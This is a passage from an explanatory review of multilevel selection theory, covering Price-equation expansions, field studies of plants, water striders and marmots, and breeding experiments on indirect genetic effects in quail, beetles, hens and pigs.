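*Hierarchical Selection Theory and Sex Ratios I. General Solutions for Structured Populations* (Frank, 1986) used the expansion to study how many sons and daughters a mother should produce. In one model, N mated females found each group, their offspring mate within it, and the mated daughters leave to found new groups. A group with more daughters produces more founders, but a mother with more sons gets a larger share of the matings within her group.

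The balance also depends on selection inside the individual, because genes differ in how they pass to sons and daughters. If females settle at random, the stable proportion of males is

r = ½ × R × (N − 1)/N

where R measures how much more a gene gains through sons than through daughters. R is 1 for ordinary genes in species with two copies of each gene, so with two founders a quarter of the offspring should be male. With many founders, the proportion approaches one half. R is 2 for a gene that passes only from father to son, if that gene controls the sex ratio, and 0 for one that passes only from mother to daughter. With two founders, the first kind of gene favours half males and the second favours none. Observed sex ratios agreed with the theory in direction but not always in size, and Frank considered many of the model's assumptions unrealistic.

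Biologists have also applied this reasoning to clades, sets of species descended from a common ancestor. Frank's *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* describes Leigh Van Valen's 1975 analysis of sexual and asexual species. Van Valen assumed that sexual species split more often and go extinct less often, but that asexual species keep arising from them because asexual reproduction has a short-term advantage. If μ is the rate at which sexual species give rise to asexual ones and s is the strength of selection between clades, the equilibrium proportion of asexual species is roughly μ/s. For example, if μ is 0.01 and s is 0.1, about 10% of species would be asexual.

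Selection on individuals enters this model only through μ, the transmission term for clades. This is convenient for palaeontologists, who can count species but rarely the offspring of individual animals. However, a clade's fitness here is its output of species, as in MLS2, so we cannot add the resulting term to terms based on counts of individual offspring.

The expansion also works outside biology. *Spatial Selection and the Multiscale Dynamics of Urban Change* (Kemp, Fürsich and colleagues, 2025) applied it to incomes in the Chicago area from 2014 to 2019. The smallest units were census block groups of about 1,000 people, nested in census tracts, communities and counties. The trait was the logarithm of a unit's average income, and fitness was the growth of its share of the population. Selection was therefore positive when population shifted towards richer places.

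In the near north and northwest of the city, population shifted towards richer tracts but towards poorer block groups within them. Across the metropolitan area, selection within tracts reduced income growth by only 1.4% of its value. Its size averaged 13.6% in individual tracts, but positive and negative values largely cancelled out. Strong selection in opposite directions can therefore produce a small term, so researchers should report how much the covariances vary between units as well as their average.

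*The Mathematics of Evolution* (LaGatta 2022) gives the most general version of the expansion, using measure theory to cover populations with a continuous range of types. Its levels are successive steps of descent, with individuals grouped by their ancestor. The terms add up to the correct total, but they differ from the usual between-group and within-group terms when families differ in size. Suppose one ancestor has three descendants and another has one, and all four descendants have a trait value of 1 and the same fitness. LaGatta's formula gives +0.25 between families and −0.25 within them, even though there are no differences for selection to act on. Weighting each family by its size, as Price did, gives zero for both.

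### When higher units reproduce more slowly

Larger units usually reproduce less often than their members. The three-level equation still applies in its MLS1 form, where a region can contribute to the between-region term without founding another region.

However, all three terms must cover the same interval, and over a long interval w has to count surviving descendants several generations later, not just offspring. *Chemical Heredity as Group Selection at the Molecular Level* (2018) simulates assemblies of molecules, the higher-level units, which grow by recruiting new molecules and then split. It treats the recruiting molecule as the parent of the one that joins, and calculates the Price terms over the interval from one split to the next.

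Frank explains that if group size is limited, the balance shifts towards traits that succeed within groups as more rounds of selection occur within groups for each round between them. For example, a parasite may evolve through many generations inside one host, becoming more competitive and more harmful. This affects the parasite population in the long run only if the harmful forms reach new hosts, so extra rounds of selection inside a host make little difference if those forms usually die with it.

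*Variational methods for Learning Multilevel Genetic Algorithms using the Kantorovich Monad* (2024) models levels that reproduce at different rates by letting only one level reproduce at each step. The expected change is then the average of the changes at each level, weighted by how often that level reproduces. In the population of sixteen, suppose that units at the chosen level reproduce in proportion to their mean fitness, while the larger units containing them keep their sizes. The carriers' share rises by 0.0625 when regions reproduce and by 0.067 when groups do, but falls by 0.031 when individuals do. If regions and groups reproduce equally often, the carriers' expected share rises in the first step only if individuals reproduce less than about 67% of the time.

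*Towards a mechanistic foundation of evolutionary theory* objects that the Price equation does not describe multilevel processes at all, because it only records individuals over one generation. The objection is too strong for MLS1, where researchers want to explain the fate of individuals. It is fair when researchers want to explain how regions or groups themselves multiply, which requires a record of when they form, split and disappear.

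Differences in generation time also mean that a census will find units at different stages of life. A new colony and an established one may have the same number of members but very different prospects. Gardner handles such differences between individuals by analysing each class separately and weighting it by its reproductive value, which is its expected contribution to the distant future if the genes under study had no effect. Colonies of different ages would need a similar correction.

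### Memberships that do not nest

The three-level equation requires each individual to belong to one group and each group to one region, but real boundaries may cross. Some Chicago tracts lay in more than one community, and some communities in more than one county. Kemp and colleagues assigned each tract to the community that contained its centre, and divided communities such as Naperville at the county line. This makes the arithmetic exact, but the terms partly depend on the rule for assigning tracts.

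Sometimes two kinds of membership cross completely. Suppose the four groups in the population of sixteen also belong to two clans. One clan contains the all-carrier group in region 1 and the group without carriers in region 2, and the other contains the two mixed groups.

| Larger unit | Between larger units | Between groups within them | Within groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.125 |
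| Clan | 0 | 0.5 | −0.125 |

Both rows are correct, but regions and clans cannot be successive levels of one hierarchy because neither contains the other. A regression can include both the region mean and the clan mean, as long as every individual belongs to one region and one clan. Each coefficient times the variance of its mean still gives the part of the change associated with that mean. In this example the two clans have the same mean, so the regression could not estimate a clan effect.

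Individuals may also divide their time between groups. Frank allows a descendant with several ancestors to count fractionally towards each of them, and the same method works for group membership. An animal that spends 70% of its time in one group and 30% in another can count as 0.7 of a member of the first and 0.3 of the second. The terms still add up exactly, but each fractional member is assigned the animal's total fitness, so 30% of its offspring would be attributed to the second group even if they all resulted from help it received in the first.

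## Measuring group-level selection in wild populations

Most field studies of group selection use two-level contextual analysis and report selection gradients. A gradient is a coefficient like c1 or c2, calculated using standardised traits and each individual's fitness divided by the average fitness. If the individual gradient for height is 0.5, a plant one standard deviation taller than another in the same group leaves more seeds, and the difference is half the population average. Nobody knows the true fitness rule in the wild, so a group gradient may also reflect fertile soil or another hidden cause.

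### Jewelweed and sea rocket

*Multilevel Selection in Natural Populations of Impatiens capensis* (Stevens, Goodnight and Kalisz 1995), the jewelweed study that Goodnight used to illustrate soft selection, was the first to separate individual from group selection on traits in a natural population. It recorded survival to first reproduction for two years and, for one year, also counted seeds from open flowers and from closed flowers, which pollinate themselves. Individual and group selection acted in opposite directions when fitness was measured by survival or by seeds from closed flowers. The study found only individual selection when fitness was measured by seeds from open flowers. *Density-Dependent Multilevel Selection in the Great Lakes Sea Rocket* (Donohue 2004) describes the opposing forces on jewelweed size as similar in strength.

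Stevens and colleagues observed plants where they grew, so differences in soil or light could have affected the result. Good soil makes a plant's neighbours large and also helps the plant itself, which would produce a positive group effect. The group effect on closed flowers was negative, so uneven soil probably made it look weaker than it was. Donohue also describes a 1996 experiment in which Kelly altered the shape of some jewelweed plants and found that the fitness of other plants in their groups changed.

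Donohue ran two field experiments on the sea rocket (*Cakile edentula*), an annual plant of Great Lakes beaches. Wind and water carry some of its seeds away, but others stay attached to the dead mother plant and sprout there in dense clumps. Dispersal therefore affects both how closely related and how crowded neighbours are.

Donohue (2003), in *The Influence of Neighbor Relatedness on Multilevel Selection*, varied relatedness in clumps of 20 seedlings about five centimetres across. In some clumps, all 20 were siblings. In others, four siblings grew among 16 plants from either one other family or a mixture of families. The 2004 experiment used siblings throughout and varied density, with seedlings growing singly in plots 25 centimetres wide, in double rows of eight, or in tight clumps of 20. Fitness in both experiments was the number of fruit segments, which usually contain one seed each.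 The table gives the gradients for stem mass, with standard errors in brackets.

| Neighbours | Plants | Individual gradient | Group gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siblings | 478 | 1.43 (0.36) | 1.36 (0.46) |
| Another family | 480 | 0.61 (0.35) | 0.42 (0.30) |
| Mixed families | 498 | 1.33 (0.53) | 0.84 (0.65) |
| Siblings, low density | 116 | 3.12 (2.03) | 1.14 (1.72) |
| Siblings, intermediate density | 296 | 3.59 (0.84) | −1.81 (0.57) |
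| Siblings, high density | 745 | 5.73 (2.39) | −0.31 (0.82) |

In the first experiment, only the sibling clumps had a statistically significant group gradient. Donohue suggests this is partly because sibling clumps differed more from each other, which gives group selection more variation to act on. However, the three group gradients do not differ significantly when average fitness is set to 1 within each treatment, as in the table. They do differ when Donohue uses one scale for all three treatments. This raises the sibling gradients at both levels by at least half and lowers those for plants among another family by about a third. The reason is probably that sibling clumps produced the most fruit, so a given proportional difference between plants represents more seeds.

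Uneven ground could also explain part of the result. A damp patch of sand makes all the plants on it heavy and fruitful, which would produce a positive group gradient for stem mass, and all three gradients are positive. Donohue removed differences between sites and found similar results, but clumps at the same site were 20 centimetres apart and may still have had different conditions. Damp sand does not easily explain why plants in sibling clumps did worse when their neighbours were taller (a gradient of −0.90).

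The density experiment was designed to test for such hidden causes. Plants at low density hardly interact, so a group gradient there would suggest that the ground was responsible. Donohue found no significant gradient, but the estimate is too uncertain to rule out an effect of the ground. Its standard error of 1.72 makes it compatible with values from about −2 to 4.5, a range that includes both significant group gradients in the table.

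At intermediate density, plants did better among lighter neighbours. Good ground would produce the opposite pattern, so this is the most convincing sign of a real group effect in either experiment. At high density there was no overall group effect, but a separate analysis suggested that plants in the centre of a clump benefited from short, heavy neighbours, as in the sibling clumps of 2003, while those at the edge may have responded in the opposite way. When Donohue pooled the three densities, the group gradient for stem mass was only −0.61 and not significant, so a study that ignored density could have missed group selection.

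Unlike jewelweed, sea rocket showed no sign of soft selection. Clumps of larger plants produced more fruit in both experiments.

### Water striders, fungus beetles and Utah families

*The Role of Multilevel Selection in the Evolution of Sexual Conflict* (2010), by Eldakar and colleagues, examined aggression in male water striders that could move freely between experimental pools, using matings as the measure of fitness. Females left pools with aggressive males and gathered around calmer ones, which increased the differences between pools and strengthened group selection against aggression. Aggressive males also moved, which partly offset this effect.

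For *The Group-Level Consequences of Sexual Conflict in Multigroup Populations*, Eldakar and Gallup put 30 males and 30 females into six isolated laboratory pools, three with a higher average level of male aggression than the others. Because mating counts don't measure how many young survive, they calculated a male's fitness as his share of the matings in his pool multiplied by the number of adults the pool was expected to produce. The standardised individual effect of aggression on fitness was 0.393, and the group effect was −0.485.

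The researchers assigned the males to pools and balanced the females' mating histories, so hidden differences between pools are less of a concern than in the field. But there were only six pools, and a regression on 30 males treats them as 30 independent tests of the group effect. The experiment also bears on the proposal to test the two methods by confining females. These females could not leave, and both kinds of pool produced about the same number of eggs, but only 57% hatched in the more aggressive pools, compared with 80% in the calmer ones. Confinement would therefore not remove the whole effect of aggression on a group's output.

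Eldakar, Dlugos and colleagues (2010), in *Population structure influences sexual conflict in wild populations of water striders*, looked for the evolutionary result of group-level selection in Arizona streams. They reasoned that males in isolated pools have to live with the consequences of harassing females, while males in a stream that always flows can move on, so selection should favour less aggressive males where pools are isolated. In the stream that flowed all year, about 22% of marked striders changed pools within 48 hours, compared with less than 2% in two streams that often shrink to separate pools. As predicted, males in the flowing stream were more aggressive. Within each stream, the males that moved were also more aggressive than those that stayed.

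This evidence is only indirect. Few striders mated in one of the streams with isolated pools, so the comparison of behaviour involved one stream of each kind, about 500 metres apart in elevation. Even with hundreds of observations, it cannot separate the effect of water flow from that of temperature or anything else that differed between the two streams. The researchers also did not measure fitness in the streams, so they had no gradients to compare with those from the laboratory.

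In a 2011 study of fungus beetles by Formica and colleagues, individual selection was stronger than group selection, according to the preprint of *Abundant empirical evidence of multilevel selection revealed by a bibliometric review*, a review by Marín, Clark and colleagues published in 2026. The beetle study's title states that "phenotypic assortment" mediates the effect of social selection. In the neighbour approach, assortment is Cov(N, x). If there were no assortment, the size of neighbours could strongly affect a beetle's fitness but would not change the average size of beetles in the next generation.

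In 2013, Moorad applied contextual analysis to people, using 55 years of records on polygyny and polyandry from the Utah Population Database. The groups were families and the trait was mating success. Relatives share wealth and social standing, which could affect both how many spouses people have and how many children they raise. A family-level gradient would therefore be weak evidence that one person's marriages affect the fitness of relatives.

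### A retracted spider experiment

In 2014 Pruitt and Goodnight reported in *Nature* that group selection had adapted the make-up of spider colonies to local conditions. Their evidence came from a field experiment lasting 14 to 18 months, which would have made it more direct than the evidence from most of the studies above. Grinsted, Bilde and Gilbert disputed the conclusion in *No conclusive evidence of group selection in spiders*.

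A hearings committee later found that Pruitt had breached the university's research integrity policy in connection with this paper, according to McMaster University's *Research Integrity* summary of findings. Retraction Watch's *Spider researcher Jonathan Pruitt faked data in multiple papers, university finds* (2023) covers the wider investigation. *Nature* has retracted the paper, so it is not evidence for or against group selection.

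### Nineteen years of marmot networks

Groups in the wild are rarely as easy to identify as the breeding pairs in *The importance of selection at the level of the pair*, a 25-year study of birds. For *Multilevel selection on individual and group social behaviour in the wild*, Philson, Martin and Blumstein (2025) had to infer the groups of yellow-bellied marmots at seven colony sites in Colorado. They linked marmots that used the same burrow or appeared at the same place within a day of each other. An algorithm then assigned each marmot to one group per year.

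Within these groups, the researchers built social networks from friendly contacts such as grooming, greeting and play. Grouping by shared space was sensible, because grouping by friendly contact would have made every group look socially close by definition. Adult males often mix with several groups, so they added each male to the network of every group in which he had a recorded contact, but counted his fitness only in his original group.

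They measured four social traits at both levels. For an individual, these were its number of social partners, its closeness to everyone else in the network, how firmly it was embedded in the group, and how often its partners also interacted with each other (clustering). For a group, they were the proportion of possible relationships that existed, the average closeness of members, how hard the network was to split, and its overall clustering. The four fitness measures were survival over the summer, survival through hibernation, whether a female weaned any young, and how many she weaned if she did. The table shows which social traits were associated with higher fitness, with the two measures of reproduction combined.

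| Fitness measure | Marmots | Individual traits | Group traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | Adult females | Fewer partners; closer to the rest of the group | None |
| Hibernation survival | Adult females | None | Harder to split; less clustered |
| Hibernation survival | Adult males | None | Members less close |
| Hibernation survival | Yearling males | None | Harder to split |
| Hibernation survival | Yearling females | None | None |
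| Summer survival | Adults of both sexes | None | None |

Philson and colleagues suggest that marmots in groups that are hard to split hibernate at the same time and keep each other warm. Social contact takes time and energy, which may be why females with fewer social partners reproduced better.

A female's own position was related to her reproduction, and her group's structure was related to her winter survival. The evidence for multilevel selection comes from combining these results, which is reasonable because reproduction and survival both affect lifetime fitness. However, the study did not find significant effects at both the individual and group levels on the same measure of fitness.

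#### How many marmots the study covers

The introduction gives 723 individuals in 172 groups, but the methods section gives 1,294 individuals in 180 groups. The figure of 1,294 almost certainly counts each marmot once for every year it appears. The networks contain 42,369 interactions, and each involves two animals, which makes 84,738 appearances. Dividing these by 1,294 gives 65.5, close to the reported average of 66.2 interactions per marmot per year. If 1,294 were the number of different marmots, the 338 seen in more than one year would raise the total to at least 1,632 marmot-years, and the average could be no more than 52.

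There were probably 723 marmots, observed for an average of 1.8 years each. The difference between 172 and 180 groups is unexplained but too small to matter much. The individual regressions used far less data than either total suggests. The hibernation results are based on 324 observations of 134 adult females, 109 observations of 58 adult males, and 119 observations of yearling males.

#### Six significant results out of 52

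The eight final regressions contain 52 coefficients for social traits. If none of these traits had any effect, we would still expect two or three coefficients to be significant at the 5% level by chance. Six were, which suggests that some effects are real, but we can't tell which. Some of the group effects lost significance when the researchers adjusted for multiple testing. They assumed eight comparisons, and adjusting for all 52 would be stricter.

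The group effects are probably also less certain than their p-values suggest. Marmots in the same group and year have the same group traits and experience many of the same conditions. The regressions account for repeated observations of the same marmot and for differences between years, but not for this similarity between groupmates.

Shared conditions may also have biased the estimates. The researchers controlled for group size, body mass and whether a colony was at higher or lower elevation, but not for the particular colony. A good burrow could keep a group together and help its members survive the winter, even if the group's social structure had no effect on survival. Philson and colleagues agree that only experiments can rule out hidden causes.

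#### Whether the group gradients were as strong

The average gradient was 0.76 (standard error 0.26) for individual traits and 1.03 (standard error 0.43) for group traits. Philson and colleagues conclude that selection on group structure was at least as strong as selection on individual behaviour. If the two errors are independent, the difference of 0.27 has a standard error of about 0.5, so the data are also compatible with stronger selection on individuals.

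These averages appear to ignore whether an effect was positive or negative, which makes uncertain estimates look strong. For example, if a trait has no effect and the standard error is 1, the estimate will still differ from zero by 0.8 on average. Group effects are usually harder to estimate, so this probably inflates their average more.

The coefficients for survival and litter size are also on different scales, so averaging them does not give a meaningful measure of the strength of selection. A coefficient of 1 would raise an 80% chance of surviving to about 92% in the survival regressions, but would multiply the expected number of young by 2.7 in the litter-size regression.

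Scaling the individual traits within each group also limits the comparison, because it removes any covariance between individual and group traits. On this scale, even a large group gradient contributes nothing to change in the individual trait. To find out whether group structure makes marmots in general more or less sociable, researchers would need to know whether marmots in well-connected groups are more sociable than marmots elsewhere, and they can't learn this from traits scaled within groups.

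Philson and colleagues also respond to an old argument against group selection, which holds that selection on individuals should be more effective because individuals die and reproduce faster than groups do. That premise is false for marmots, since those that reach adulthood live about four years on average, while their groups change every year. This does not mean that selection on groups must be stronger, because short-lived groups help a trait to spread only if regrouping keeps producing differences between groups.

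### Why 280 supporting studies are not a success rate

Marín and colleagues searched the literature up to 2024 and found 280 studies supporting multilevel selection, 180 from laboratories and 100 from natural populations. They present this as a reply to the common claim that multilevel selection lacks empirical support. The count is a good reply to the claim that nobody has studied multilevel selection, but it does not measure how common group selection is.

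To estimate how common group-level selection is, we would need to know how many populations researchers had tested, including those where they found no group effect. A hundred positive studies could come from 110 attempts or from 1,000. Marín and colleagues searched for papers that used the terms "multilevel selection" or "group selection", which biologists who find no group effect have less reason to use. They also expect a bias towards publishing positive results.

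Their inclusion rule makes the problem worse. Of 414 empirical papers, they excluded 166 that described group selection only as a possible or plausible explanation. They call this rule strict, and it does remove weak evidence, but it also excludes papers by cautious authors and keeps those by confident ones, whatever the quality of their data. A rate calculated from the remaining papers would be too high.

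Marín and colleagues count a study as "support" if it explicitly measured selection at different levels, even if the higher level turned out not to matter, so their total is not a count of positive results. They mention two earlier marmot studies, by Philson and Blumstein, in which group structure had little effect. Their definition of multilevel selection is also broad. It includes any case where a group's make-up affects its members' reproduction, so soft selection would qualify.

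The description of the 100 studies as research in natural populations is also only partly accurate. The review's preprint calls them "in situ" studies, and its breakdown by topic includes 23 on farm animals, ten on cultural evolution, and four that compare species using evolutionary trees. Only 25 of the 100 used contextual analysis, and in 13 of those the researchers manipulated the population, as Donohue did.

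### Comparing gradients across levels

Marín and colleagues could extract coefficients from 19 of the 25 contextual analyses. They plotted the effects of individual and group size, or of traits closely related to size. The two levels sometimes favoured the same trait and sometimes opposed each other, and in both cases either could be stronger. In the preprint's abstract, but not the published one, they describe the strength of selection as "comparable across levels". They also list ten studies in the preprint in which individual selection was stronger, including those on fungus beetles and on freely moving water striders. They did not calculate an average across studies, so "comparable" only describes the plot.

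At least one of their examples seems to be wrong. They cite Donohue's density experiment as a case where individual and group selection were similar in strength and direction, but the two opposed each other at intermediate density, the only density with significant group selection. The description fits Donohue's earlier experiment with sibling clumps much better, where the gradients for stem mass were 1.43 and 1.36.

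Group means vary less than individuals do, so those nearly equal gradients do not mean that the two levels contributed equally to evolutionary change. About 36% of the variance in stem mass was between the sibling clumps, so the standard deviation of the clump means was about 0.6 times that of individual plants. If Donohue measured each trait in its own standard deviations, the group contribution is about 0.6 × 1.36 = 0.8, compared with 1.4 for the individual contribution. If both traits were measured in standard deviations of individual plants, the group contribution is 0.36 × 1.36 = 0.5. To compare the levels across studies, reviewers would therefore need the share of variance between groups as well as the gradients.

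## From selection to response: indirect genetic effects

The selection gradients measured in sea rockets and marmots describe which individuals did best within one generation. They do not predict what the next generation will look like, because that also depends on inheritance. If heavy sea rockets are heavy only because they grew on damp sand, selection for stem mass will not change stem mass in the next generation.

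Breeders make the prediction with the breeder's equation:

Δx̄ = h²S

The selection differential, S, is the average trait of the parents, weighted by their number of offspring, minus the population average. It equals Cov(w, x)/w̄. The heritability, h², is the share of the trait's variance that comes from genetic effects that add up. It is also the slope of offspring trait on parent trait, so the average trait changes by h²S in the next generation. This is Okasha and Otsuka's formula S × h + b without the copying error b. Here h² stands for their h, not its square. If the plants in a field average 20 centimetres, the chosen parents average 24 and h² is 0.25, the offspring will average 21.

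The breeder's equation assumes that an individual's genes affect only its own trait. *Associative Effects*, a textbook chapter on the genetics of interacting individuals, describes a 1963 study of barley in which this assumption failed. Varieties that yielded well in mixed plots yielded poorly in single-variety plots, where the highest yields came from varieties that had done badly in mixtures. The plants that did well in mixtures had probably been taking light, water and nutrients from their neighbours, which gives no advantage when their neighbours do the same.

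The effect of a plant's genes on its neighbours' yield is an indirect genetic effect. Such effects give groups another way to inherit their traits, because a plot's yield depends on both how well each plant grows and how the plants affect each other.

### Direct and social breeding values

In 1967 the geneticist Bruce Griffing divided an individual's inherited influence into two parts. The direct breeding value, A_D, is the effect of an individual's genes on its own trait. The social breeding value, A_S, is the effect of those genes on the trait of each groupmate. An individual's trait is the sum of the population average, its own A_D, the A_S of every groupmate, and whatever is not inherited.

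In a group of n, an individual has n − 1 groupmates, so its total breeding value is

A_T = A_D + (n − 1)A_S

This is what the individual's genes contribute to the population average, but only the A_D part appears in its own trait. *Associative Effects* illustrates the consequences with a group of four unrelated individuals, where the population average is 20 and the environment has no effect.

| Individual | A_D | A_S | Received from groupmates | Trait | A_T |
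|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | −4 | 4 | 33 | −3 |
| 2 | 5 | −1 | 1 | 26 | 2 |
| 3 | −6 | 2 | −2 | 12 | 0 |
| 4 | −8 | 3 | −3 | 9 | 1 |

Suppose a breeder picks individuals 1 and 2, which have the highest trait values. Their offspring inherit the average of their parents' breeding values, here 7 for A_D and −2.5 for A_S. In groups of four, the offspring will have an average trait value of 20 + 7 − 3 × 2.5 = 19.5. The average falls despite a selection differential of +9.5 because the individuals with the highest direct values do the most harm to their groupmates. Breeding from the two smallest individuals would raise the average to 20.5. Breeding from individuals 2 and 4, which have the highest total breeding values, would raise it the most, to 21.5.

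A total breeding value is calculated for one group size and can change at another. Individual 2 has a total of +2 in groups of four, but if it did the same harm to each groupmate in groups of eight, its total would be 5 − 7 = −2. Constant harm per groupmate is realistic for a tree that shades every plant beneath it. An animal that eats 500 grams a day from a shared supply takes less from each groupmate in a larger group, so its total effect stays the same. Griffing (1968), in *Selection in Reference to Biological Groups II*, concluded that if group size changes after selection, selecting the best individuals or the best groups can lower the average.

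### Relatives and group performance

Bijma, Muir and van Arendonk pointed out in *Multilevel selection 1* that standard theory could not explain why some traits fail to respond to selection among individuals. Total breeding values provide an explanation. If the direct and social breeding values have variances V_D and V_S and covariance C, the variance of the total breeding value is V_T = V_D + 2(n − 1)C + (n − 1)²V_S.

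1. Breeders rank candidates on some criterion, such as body weight. The response is i × Cov(criterion, A_T)/SD(criterion), where SD is the standard deviation and i, the selection intensity, is the number of standard deviations by which the chosen parents exceed the average.
2. If the criterion is an individual's own trait and groupmates are unrelated, the covariance is K = V_D + (n − 1)C. V_S is missing because an individual's social value affects only others.
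3. If groupmates have relatedness r, their social values resemble the individual's own, so its trait reveals something about its social value. The covariance becomes rV_T + (1 − r)K.
4. Breeders can also add the groupmates' traits to the criterion, each with a weight g. The covariance is then [g + r + (n − 2)gr]V_T + (1 − g)(1 − r)K.

Individual selection corresponds to g = 0 and group selection to g = 1. K is negative if direct and social values conflict strongly enough, and individual selection among unrelated groupmates then produces a response opposite to the one intended. V_T is a variance and cannot be negative, so pure group selection never produces such a reversed response if group size stays the same. Increasing relatedness or group weight makes the response depend less on K and more on V_T, and the two effects reinforce each other through the product gr.

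Group selection can still be slower than individual selection. If there are no social effects and groupmates are unrelated, its response is 1/√n as large, or 20% in groups of 25. *Associative Effects* also uses estimates for the survival of hens in cages of four, where direct and social values do not conflict. With unrelated cage-mates and a selection intensity of 1, the predicted gain is 9.7 days from selecting individuals, 9.6 from selecting cages, and 10.7 from selection with a group weight of 0.5.

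### Quail in family cages

Japanese quail are aggressive and sometimes cannibalistic, so social effects on their growth should be strong. In 2005 Muir estimated the variances for weight at six weeks in cages of 16 as V_D = 33.7 and V_S = 2.87, and the covariance as C = −5.5. K is then 33.7 − 15 × 5.5 = −48.8, so breeding from the heaviest birds in cages of unrelated quail should make the next generation lighter. V_T is 514, so the predicted response becomes positive once relatedness within cages exceeds about 0.09.

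These estimates were probably biased, because cage-mates also resemble each other for non-genetic reasons. Muir, Bijma and Schinckel (2013), in *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail*, adjusted them to V_D = 24.6, V_S = 1.04 and C = −1.2. The adjusted values give K = +6.6 and V_T = 223, so individual selection should work, but barely. The adjustment assumes a bias of the same size as in another study, so the sign of K remains uncertain.

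The table gives the gains in grams that the formula predicts from the adjusted values. The unit of time is the researchers' "mini-generation", about a fifth of a full generation.

| Cage-mates | g = 0 (individual selection) | g = 0.2 | g = 1 (group selection) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 0.12 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| Half-siblings | 0.96 | 1.58 | 1.65 |

Housing half-siblings together should increase the response to individual selection eightfold. Even a small weight on groupmates gives most of the benefit of group selection.

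Muir and colleagues tested the effect of housing by using the same standard method to select for body weight at 43 days in two sets of quail, one caged with half-siblings and the other with unrelated birds. The method ignores social effects but uses relatives' records to judge each bird. In the half-sibling cages those relatives were also cage-mates, which was roughly equivalent to giving the group a weight of 0.23 in selection.

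Weight rose by 1.30 grams per mini-generation (standard error 0.31) in the family cages and by 0.13 (standard error 0.40) in the others. The researchers had predicted 1.8 and 0.1, and the formula above gives 1.6 for the family cages, so the theory predicted the results fairly well. Birds that died early counted as weighing zero, but this explains little of the difference. Mortality was 6.6% in the family cages and 8.5% in the others, which would account for a gap of about two grams if a bird weighs 100 grams, while the trends imply a gap of about 20 grams by the end. The paper describes only one line of quail for each kind of housing, so chance genetic changes may have contributed.

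### Selecting whole populations of beetles

Wade's beetle experiments, published in 1976 and 1977, were the first experimental studies of group selection. Wade set up 48 populations of the flour beetle *Tribolium castaneum*, each with 16 founders, and counted the beetles after 37 days. To select for large populations, Wade took as many sets of 16 as possible from the largest population, then from the second largest, and so on until there were 48 new populations. A population of 200 could therefore found twelve new ones. For comparison, Wade founded other populations without regard to size.

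Wade (1976) reported a response within three or four rounds, and the selected populations sometimes differed from the controls by more than 200%. Over nine rounds, the control populations shrank from more than 200 adults to about 50, which Wade attributed to individual selection within them. The populations selected for large size also became less cannibalistic. This fits the theory of social effects, since a beetle that eats others may benefit but makes its population smaller.

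According to Goodnight, group selection experiments have always produced larger responses than classical models predict. One reason is that those models assumed members of the selected groups would mix before forming new groups. Wade instead founded each new population from a single old one, which allowed differences between populations to build up over several generations. Another reason is that selection on groups can act on interactions between individuals, which selection on individuals may not be able to do.

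In 1990, Goodnight tested the role of interactions by selecting communities of two flour beetle species, *T. castaneum* and *T. confusum*, for population size or emigration rate in one of the species. All four traits, two in each species, responded to selection. When Goodnight separated the species, the differences between the selected lines disappeared. Adding an unselected strain of the missing species restored the differences in emigration but not those in population size. The response in population size therefore depended on keeping the two selected strains together.

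The experiments also produced reversals like the one in the group of four. *Experimental studies of group selection* (2000) reports that individual selection for large leaf area led to plants with smaller leaves, and individual selection for high emigration in beetles reduced emigration. In Goodnight's 1985 version of the plant experiment, which used groups of 16 *Arabidopsis* plants, selecting whole groups with large leaves increased leaf area.

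Group selection does not always work, even in the laboratory. When Dimond selected vials of wasps, population size did not increase. The successful experiments show that groups can pass on their differences, at least when an experimenter chooses which groups reproduce.

### Hens selected by the cage

Commercial egg producers keep several hens in a cage, where aggressive birds may injure or kill the others. Selecting the best individual layers can increase this harm if those hens do well at their cage-mates' expense. Muir (1996), in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, therefore housed each sire family, the daughters of one father, together in a cage and kept or rejected the whole family. According to *Associative Effects*, the cages held nine birds.

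| | Generation 2 | Generation 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Annual mortality | 68% | 8.8% |
| Days survived in the year | 169 | 348 |
| Eggs per hen per day | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Eggs per hen housed | 91 | 237 |

Eggs per hen rose mostly because the hens survived twice as long, though their daily rate of laying also rose by about 30%. Most of the change in survival had occurred by the third generation. By the sixth, mortality was about the same as among unselected hens living alone (9.1%), so Muir suggested that farmers might no longer need to trim these birds' beaks.

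The unselected hens lived in single-bird cages, so we can't tell from them how mortality in shared cages would have changed without selection. Better feed or management could have caused some of the improvement. A companion paper with the same main title, by Craig and Muir (1996), helps with this problem because it compared selected and unselected hens with intact beaks in cages of twelve. *Associative Effects* reports that the selected birds had significantly fewer injuries from pecking.

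The hens in each cage were relatives, so the experiment did not separate group selection from kinship, and both r and g in the formula were above zero. Muir and colleagues also report that the response in the first generations was larger than the selection differential, which implies a heritability above 1. This is impossible under the ordinary breeder's equation, where heritability is a share of the trait's variance. With social effects, V_T can exceed the trait's variance because much of an individual's genetic influence appears in the traits of others.

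### How much heritable variation is social

The ratio of V_T to the trait's variance, which Bijma and colleagues write as T², measures how much heritable variation is available to selection. *Associative Effects* reports Bergsma and colleagues' 2008 estimates from more than 14,000 pigs in pens of 6 to 12.

| Trait | Direct heritability | T² |
|---|---|---|
| Growth rate | 0.21 | 0.71 |
| Feed intake | 0.17 | 0.70 |
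| Back fat | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| Muscle depth | 0.21 | 0.32 |

Social effects matter much more for growth and feeding than for body composition. For growth, the variance in social effects (V_S) was 51, compared with 1,522 for direct effects (V_D). But the total heritable variance (V_T) includes V_S multiplied by (n − 1)², where n is the group size. In a pen of nine, V_S therefore contributes 64 × 51 = 3,264, more than twice as much as V_D. Some early studies left out this multiplier and concluded that social effects hardly mattered. In hens, a similar analysis raised the estimated heritable share of variance in survival from 0.07 to 0.20.

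Such estimates are easy to get wrong. An analysis of the same pigs that ignored both pens and social effects estimated the heritability of growth at 0.37, well above 0.21. A model that includes social genetic effects will exaggerate them if it leaves out non-genetic influences between penmates. To separate the effect of an animal's own genes from that of its relatives' genes, researchers also need at least two families in each group and each family in at least two groups. Researchers who use family cages can therefore get a good response to selection, but they can't tell how much of it was social.

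### Social selection gradients and the group effect

Field biologists often measure the influence of social partners with a method that Wolf, Brodie and Moore (1999), in *Interacting Phenotypes and the Evolutionary Process. II. Selection Resulting from Social Interactions*, proposed. They regress an individual's relative fitness, w/w̄, on its own trait and the average trait of its partners:

w/w̄ = a + β_N x + β_S N + e

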